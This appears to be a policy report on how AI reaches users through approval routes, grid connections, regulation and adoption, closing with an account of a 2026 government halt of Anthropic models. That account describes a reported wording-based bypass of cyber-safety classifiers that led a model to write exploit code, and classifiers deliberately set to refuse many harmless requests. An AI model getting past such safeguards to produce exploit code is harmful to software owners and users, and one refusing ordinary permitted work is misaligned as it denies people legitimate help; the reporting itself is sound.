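FedRAMP's new route, called 20x, deals with the earlier steps by removing the need for a sponsor and replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks. The first pilot produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions, all at the "Low" security level, which is for data whose loss would do limited harm. A long government shutdown delayed the start of the second pilot until November 2025, and FedRAMP expected it to run until March 2026. By the middle of 2026 the route had become permanent, according to Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software.

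In August 2025, the General Services Administration (2025), which runs much federal purchasing, gave AI services a further advantage by telling FedRAMP to put AI chat services for federal workers near the front of the queue. To qualify, a service had to be in demand among agencies and on the government's standard purchasing schedule, and its provider had to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. These conditions favour companies that already sell to large organisations.

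The Defense Department adds its own requirements. It sorts data into "impact levels", and the Defense Information Systems Agency has to authorise a cloud service for the level of data the service will handle. A service with a basic FedRAMP authorisation can hold public information but not, for example, secret military plans, which need separate networks. The official responsible for each military system has to accept the remaining risk before anyone turns the system on.

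Defence officials have tried to speed this up too. In May 2025 the department began Software Fast Track, which aims to replace some of the slow paperwork with automated evidence. In December it launched GenAI.mil, an internal site that offered staff Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target for the newest models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. That would be hard to meet if every new model needed a fresh security review, so the target favours suppliers that can swap new models into a hosting platform that already has approval.

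### Data centres

A large data centre needs land, a local authority's permission to build, environmental permits for any generators, a grid connection and the building itself. A company can work on several of these at once, so the slowest usually sets the opening date. In the busiest American markets, the slowest is now often the grid connection. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports that delays of several years are becoming normal for large power users.

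Data centres and power plants apply for grid connections through different processes, which press reports often mix up. The best statistics are for power plants. Quartz (2026) reports figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that over 2,060 gigawatts of power plants and storage were seeking connections at the end of 2025, about twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Projects built between 2018 and 2024 had spent more than four years in the queue, up from less than two for those built between 2000 and 2007.

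Most of the projects in the queue will never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. Developers sometimes apply for several sites and build on the best one. Each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its studies for projects further back in the queue, so speculative applications can delay serious projects.

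A data centre can be delayed by the queue for new power plants as well as its own, because utilities generally don't connect a large customer they can't serve reliably. Companies typically ask for power within two years, according to a September 2026 article in Fortune, but American power projects that began commercial operation in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a connection. If a data centre needs a new power plant that has only just applied, its owner may have to wait three extra years or accept a provisional connection. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found that active power projects wait three to four years in the mid-Atlantic and Texas, where data centres are growing fastest. Natural gas projects get through the queue significantly faster than solar, wind and batteries.

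Construction itself can be much quicker. Elon Musk's xAI says it built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for on-site power. The turbines ran for about a year before the county health department issued a permit in July 2025. Local residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. Few companies could repeat this everywhere, since suitable buildings and turbines are scarce.

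Local opposition has become a larger risk for new data centres. Residents object to noise, water use, loss of land and possible increases in electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects, and companies can often move blocked ones elsewhere, so the total capacity lost is worth less than $64 billion.

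It is hard to say how much of a data centre's wait is due to legal process. Zoning and air permits clearly count. A grid study is also legally required, but it checks whether the wires and power plants can physically carry the extra load. A faster study doesn't help if the region needs a new transmission line.

Recent reforms mostly address the approval process. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, though states and local governments make most decisions about where to build. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the federal electricity regulator to standardise how large users connect to the grid, with studies as short as 60 days for those that agree to cut their use when power is short. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, reviews current practice and proposes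 further changes. Agreements to cut demand are promising because they reduce how much new plant the grid needs, which shortens the wait for construction as well as for approval.

### Why open routes depend on data centres

Chatbots, browser agents and third-party hosts run in data centres, so a shortage of power limits them too. A provider short of capacity may raise its prices or keep its best model for customers who pay more. It may also turn away new customers, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

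Open-weight models that people run at home need data centres only for training, but their developers mostly follow closed frontier models. If power shortages delayed the next generation of frontier models by a year, the open-weight versions would probably arrive later too.

Falling costs offset some of this. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a data centre that can provide some capability to a million users today could provide it to 25 million in two years without any new building. A delay in construction therefore slows the spread of existing capabilities only modestly. It slows the spread of new ones more, because they cost the most to run.

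### Do frontier models themselves need permission?

A frontier model can rely on all these buildings and still need nobody's approval to be released. In the United States, state laws on frontier models require developers to publish information, file reports or undergo audits, but not to wait for approval before release. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the one in Illinois. Three proposals before Congress would go further, and *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares them.

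| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No approval needed |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
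| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | No approval needed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
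| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended actions by models | Government could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

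The state laws can still delay a release. A developer that has published a safety framework may hold back a model that fails the developer's own tests, because breaking the framework could bring a fine or a lawsuit. But the company writes the framework and decides whether the model meets it. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois's annual audits let an outsider check whether companies follow their frameworks, but an audit will usually come after the release of the models it examines.

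All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Only the MONITOR Act would make every advanced model wait for a decision, as medical devices do. Where a regulator only has the power to block, a model goes ahead unless officials find a problem in time, so short staffing would lead to more releases. Where approval is required, a model has to wait until officials finish their review, so short staffing would lead to longer delays. The government has already stepped in without any of these laws, in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

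The EU's AI Act works mostly by notification. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that leading models passed several years ago. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

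The Act is stricter about some uses of AI than about the models. A company has to show that an AI system for recruitment, credit scoring or medical diagnosis meets set requirements before selling it in Europe. For most uses the company can do this assessment itself, but an outside body has to assess many medical devices. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

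China comes closer to requiring permission. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rule covers services offered to people in China, so it doesn't stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese model's weights.

The American proposals would take time to take effect even if Congress passed them quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in January 2027 they would begin in mid-2028. By then, open-weight developers would have matched most of what the best closed models can do today, even on the longer estimates of how far they lag.

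## Is permission really what makes the difference?

Medical devices, driverless taxis and data centres need permission and spread slowly, but several other things could each slow them even in a country without regulators. Their mistakes can be very expensive or fatal, and somebody has to pay for them. Many involve physical machines, and hospitals and taxi firms have to train people and reorganise work around them.

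One way to separate these causes is to compare similar capabilities that reach people with and without approval. The comparison is imperfect because regulators tend to require approval where errors do the most harm, so the version that needs approval is usually the riskier one.

### Health advice from a chatbot and from a cleared device

About 32% of US adults used a chatbot for health information in the past year, about the same share as used social media for it, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Most wanted a quick answer, but some, particularly younger adults, also had trouble affording or getting care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some users diagnose themselves or try to make sense of lab results, and that nearly all find the information helpful, though that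 doesn't mean it is correct. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that health was the most common subject in 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared with researchers, accounting for one in ten.

No figure for cleared devices is directly comparable. The 55% figure for AI that helps interpret images is a share of hospitals, and reading a scan is a different job from explaining a lab result. But the comparison shows how much depends on what a company says its product is for. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health, which connects the chatbot to a user's medical records, is not for diagnosis or treatment, so it launched without FDA clearance.

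ChatGPT Health still took 197 days to go from announcement to launch for US adults, longer than the average 510(k) decision of about 156 days, although a small group of early users got access sooner. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) dates the announcement to January 7 and the launch to July 23.

Two uses of AI within hospitals offer a closer comparison. More hospitals use AI to write up consultations, which generally needs no clearance, than to interpret images, even though cleared imaging software was available several years earlier. The same purchasing offices, lawyers and staff handled both, so slow hospital bureaucracy can't fully explain why imaging AI spread more slowly. Clearance might be part of the reason, but so might the consequences of errors, because a doctor can correct a bad note more easily than notice a tumour that the software missed.

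### Driver assistance and driverless cars

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and need no prior approval to sell driver assistance. Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015 through a software update to cars already on the road. When it recalled the software in December 2023 to add more warnings, the recall covered about 2 million cars in the United States. By comparison, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in November 2025.

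This 800-fold difference exists mostly because a driver who is paying attention can correct the system's mistakes, not because of permits. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it has to catch roughly one error a year. A driverless fleet that covers 2 million miles a week would make 200 errors a week with nobody at the wheel to catch them. Even without a regulator, a careful company would therefore sell driver assistance years before it offered a driverless service. Liability is another reason to start with driver assistance, since the human driver usually takes the blame for a crash while using it.

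Comparing Europe with North America better isolates the effect of approval. Tesla opened its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to every North American buyer in November 2022. In the European Union, where carmakers need approval before they can offer such a system, drivers were still waiting for it at the end of 2025. The company and the basic software were the same, and in both places a human driver had to supervise. The approval process probably caused some of the delay of more than three years, but it is unclear how much, because European roads and signs differ and Tesla may have put its home market first.

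Mercedes's Drive Pilot shows that permission may not be enough. It let drivers take their eyes off the road, and Mercedes accepted responsibility while the system was on. Germany approved it in 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. But the American version worked only on certain motorways in traffic slower than about 40 miles an hour, and Mercedes left the system out of its updated S-Class in early 2026.

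### Chatbots that staff bring to work

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al., 2025), a report from an MIT project, found that 40% of the companies in its sample had bought an official chatbot subscription, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The sample was small, but the pattern is consistent with the Ipsos finding that half of people who use AI for work rely only on their own accounts.

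*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) has much better data, from a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Many workers therefore started without encouragement, but an employer's support could still matter a great deal. It is hard to say how much of the 36-point difference is due to permission, because encouragement often came with training or an in-house chatbot, and employers may encourage AI where it suits the work best.

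AI use was shallow on both routes. The average time saving was about 3%, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. An employee with a personal account can rewrite an email without asking anyone, but can't connect the chatbot to the company's customer records or change how a whole department works. Employers therefore have little control over whether staff try AI, and much more over how far it changes the work.

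### AI as a "normal" technology

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical work is slow for reasons that would remain even if the law changed. They divide progress into the invention of methods, the development of products, people's decisions to adopt them, and the wider changes in firms, habits and laws that make them beneficial. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a better model does not automatically speed up the later ones.

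Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, a tool from Epic, the hospital records company, predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they already suspect sepsis.

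Epic's tool also counts against them, because hundreds of hospitals installed it although the FDA had not cleared it. Hospitals are therefore not always as cautious as the argument requires. Without a regulator, some unsafe products would probably spread quickly and lose their reputation later.

Their argument about learning is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars had to learn partly on real roads, and each version had to be safe enough to collect data in slightly harder conditions. This process took over two decades. Even if a government had waived every permit, companies would still have needed most of that time.

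A September 2025 follow-up in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology summarises its view as "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The follow-up argues that instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. But it also reports that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Having to pick a model from a menu was part of what held people back, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one update. Software companies can change some habits much faster than factory owners could.

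The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. It argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just type a treatment plan into a chatbot. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

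Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The samples and questions differ, so the 64-point gap reflects survey design more than doctors' behavior. Both sides describe use that needs no hospital approval, but they disagree about how much it matters. An unreliable chatbot can still be useful for checking a doctor's plan for mistakes, but not for writing the plan without supervision.

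AI Futures Project also thinks AI companies, governments and the military matter most. AI companies face little regulation of their internal use and know the tools better than anyone. If AI then speeds up AI research, they might develop systems capable enough to get past the remaining obstacles. The essay *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, September 2026) goes further and argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can. That seems too simple for the question of timing, since two people could agree that it will and still disagree by a decade about when hospitals would let it do so.

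Narayanan and Kapoor have held to their view in 2026, with one explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again named human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. They also complained about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This complaint is partly about permission, so the two explanations overlap more than the debate suggests.

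Software engineering is a useful test because it needs no licence or new machinery, and its workers are skilled with computers. In an undated note, Narayanan writes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and the gains for users remain unclear. People still have to decide what to build and fit the pieces together. If this is right, removing every approval requirement would still leave much of the delay.

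### Adoption before AI

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes the same acceleration among American households, from electricity to the internet. So chatbots' rapid spread partly continues a trend that began long before AI.

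The 45-year average doesn't show what caused the wait, because it mixes the effects of poverty, law, missing infrastructure and lack of skills. In a later paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that the delay before technologies reach poor countries has fallen closer to the delay in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively people use these technologies has grown.

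Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* explains how depth of use can lag by decades in a rich country. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

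Factories were slow to electrify even though no regulator had to approve an electric motor. Owners with sound old buildings had good reason to put off replacing them, and managers had to learn by trial and error how to run the new kind of factory. David's case is therefore evidence that construction and reorganisation cause delay. Chatbots need less of both, so electricity may be a better guide to AI agents that take over whole business processes than to chatbots.

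### Fast approvals and slow open routes

Covid-19 vaccines needed permission and still spread quickly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation in the United States on November 20, and the FDA granted it 21 days later. By mid-April 2021, Americans were receiving more than 3 million doses a day.

Covid-19 vaccines still needed regulators' approval, but companies overlapped their trial phases, and in July 2020 the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. Other manufacturers received public money to make doses early. Emergency authorisation had a lower standard of evidence than a full licence, though the FDA still asked for about two months of follow-up on trial participants. Governments paid for this expensive approach because each month of delay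 visibly led to more deaths, and few AI products have that kind of support.

By July 2021, the daily number of vaccinations had fallen to around half a million, although the vaccine was free to every American aged 12 or over. Adoption now depended on people's willingness to get vaccinated rather than on permission or supply.

Home robots are the opposite case. An American company generally doesn't need a licence to sell a robot that folds laundry, and robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for over 20 years, yet robots that do general housework remain rare. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, with remote human operators to help with chores it could not yet manage. Homes vary too much for today's robots, and a mistake can break things or hurt someone. Each robot also has to be built in a factory, so even without a regulator, home robots lack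 some of the advantage of software that runs on devices people already own.

AI agents in companies need no body and usually no licence, yet most were still in pilot or experimental stages in 2025, according to McKinsey data in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*. The same source reports that 40% of chief information officers expected no production use until 2026 or later. Companies may hold agents back through their own security reviews, which are a kind of permission. But agents also fall short at OpenAI and Google, which have fewer such obstacles with their own products. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data from inside the two companies, measuring the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure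 at Google. Staff may give AI harder or vaguer tasks than benchmarks contain, but companies need AI to do those tasks. Reliability is therefore probably a larger obstacle to deep use than permission.

### Forecasts sorted by route

If permission were the main cause, forecasters who ignored it would expect technologies that need permission too early and might expect those that don't too late. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. AI Forecast Ledger's unsigned website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five of the well-known predictions it tracks by August 2026 and counted four as misses. The table combines forecasts from both sources with a well-known one about driverless cars.

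| Forecast | Official approval needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | No | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records): OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | No | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | No, though employers may object | 5.7% |
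| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | No | Too early, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | No | Too early, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016: radiologists become obsolete by about 2021 | Yes, for the software | Too early |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars without steering wheels carry passengers in 2021 | Yes | Too early, and Ford dropped the plan |

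Whether a technology needs permission explains some of the forecasting errors. The two forecasts about technology that needs approval were too early, and the three that were too late were about technology that doesn't. But Altman's and Amodei's forecasts were also too early, even though no regulator blocked what either predicted.

The FDA didn't save radiologists' jobs either. It has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, most of them for reading images. Prospect reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using over 250 AI models and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. Ford had much the same problem as Waymo, which took 11 years to offer a public service even in lightly regulated Arizona.

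The forecasts divide more clearly by subject than by whether the AI needed permission. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how many people would use it and pay for it. They expected too much when they predicted that AI would take over whole jobs without a person checking the work. Who made the forecast also matters. The first three rows come from surveys and panels, and the last four from prominent people and companies, some of whom had products to sell. Bold predictions also get more attention, so a list of famous ones will contain many that were too early. Seven examples are too few to separate these explanations.

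*AI 2027* overestimated how fast capabilities would advance and underestimated how fast revenue would grow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

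### Separate dates for availability, adoption and depth

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by replacing "when will AI do this?" with three dates, each with its own evidence.

To estimate availability, the forecaster should start with the date when a model can do the task reliably enough, then add the delay for each route separately. A hosted chatbot may add almost nothing, while an open-weight model may add four to ten months. For a route that needs approval, the forecaster should list the remaining steps and work out which can overlap, as steps did for the Covid-19 vaccines, rather than rely on an official's typical review time.

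Anyone forecasting AI adoption has to define what counts as a user. Whether "half of American adults will use AI weekly" was true in spring 2026 depends on which pollster's figures are used. An earlier date is justified if the AI runs on existing equipment or is built into popular software. Forecasters should also consider the reasons people give for not using AI, since a lower price won't persuade people who aren't interested.

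Most working-age Americans already use AI, but it helps with only a small share of working hours, so a single date for "adoption" would hide several years of difference. The share of American working hours in which AI helps rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in under two years, which implies a steepness of about 0.26 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. If that pace held, AI would help with 12% of hours in early 2029 and 25% in mid-2032. Todd forecasts 12% by 2027, which would require a steepness of about 0.44 even if that means the end of the year. If the steepness were double the current 0.26, the share would reach 25% in mid-2029.

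Driverless cars show why availability and adoption should have separate dates. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within about five years. Waymo opened its public service near Phoenix about three years later than he suggested. His forecast was only modestly wrong about availability in one city, but as a forecast of adoption it was still wrong in 2026, when Californians took only about one driverless ride a month for every 25 people.

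## What happened when a government halted a released model?

In June 2026 the US government suspended two closed AI models that were already on sale. Anthropic had released them on June 9 as two versions of one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems, as it had with Mythos Preview.

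At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

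On June 26 Commerce let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports more than 100 of them, all US companies or federal agencies. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

### The reported bypass

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests that got past them. Fable then pointed out weaknesses in some software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

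Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It had deliberately set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the bypass only got through requests in that margin. Every other model it tested on the same tasks could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, anyone could already download a model with the ability that had prompted the order. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in this result.

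The administration says Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

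Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to withdraw a model, nobody could release a new one. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Much therefore depends on how serious a bypass has to be to justify a halt. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score very low for added ability, based on Anthropic's evidence. But Commerce had to act without such a scale, and it could not know whether someone would soon find a broader bypass. According to Anthropic, nobody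 had found one that unlocked a wide range of attacks by June 30.

### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about specific customers in China. It had never used one to bar all foreigners worldwide.

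Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other is a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for cutting off users in Britain or Canada.

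Lawyers also doubt that using a hosted model counts as an export. Export rules can apply when an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights. Commerce issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think Commerce doesn't have that power yet.

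Commerce's best reply may be that hosted access lets rivals distil a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical, because the export rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying is apparently not enough to make access an export.

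On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it a week later.

The same rules would apply differently to an open-weight model. Giving a foreigner the weights probably does count as releasing technology, so Commerce would have a stronger case for stopping an American developer before publication. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, and a published model would have a good claim to that exemption.

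### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department had considered the old safeguards inadequate, but Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new ones and found them extraordinarily strong.

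Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and safeguards before a broad release. It will tell them about serious bypasses of the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments is a licence requirement. However, in his letter of June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list at any time, and to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed.

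### OpenAI's delayed release

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26 OpenAI released it to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model further, and the general release followed on July 9. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

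The White House denied that OpenAI had needed approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), pointing to a June 2 executive order that rules out compulsory federal licensing of AI models. But in July Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model overnight may not feel free to refuse a request.

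Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early 2026 over military use of its models, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as punishment. The dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the White House limited a model from OpenAI, a competitor, two weeks later. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after its launch.

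### What the order could not reach

The Chinese developer Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16. The full file is 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It would take about 34 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, and few people could run it at home.

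Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and advertising. The model's download page does advertise "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

The order did not apply to GLM-5.2. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what a similar US order could have done after June 16.

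| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Anthropic switched them off within hours | American hosts and download sites could have removed it as quickly, but existing copies would have kept working |
| Reach | Every user in the world | Companies under US law, but not Z.ai or people with their own copies |
| Reversibility | Commerce restored access after 18 days | Commerce could lift its order, but nobody could undo the publication |
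| Side effects | Paying customers, allies' cyber defenders and Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access | American customers would have lost the easiest ways to use it, while users elsewhere kept theirs |

The order was so broad that it had large side effects for Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American developers at up to 70%. Some of the people who could have repaired the safeguards were therefore barred from the model until Commerce exempted them on June 26.

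Governments had a little time to test Kimi K3 before its weights were due. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested its hacking skills and published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies could warn defenders about what was coming, but because Moonshot is a Chinese company, they could not make it delay the release.

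### Were the withheld models stronger than anything people could download?

The argument for the order is that open models mattered little here because the suspended models were far more dangerous. Test results support the claim that the suspended models were stronger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared several models on two sets of hacking tasks. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward turning known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks, and CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles.

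| Model | Availability in mid-June 2026 | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | On general sale | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | On general sale | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Downloadable from June 16 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

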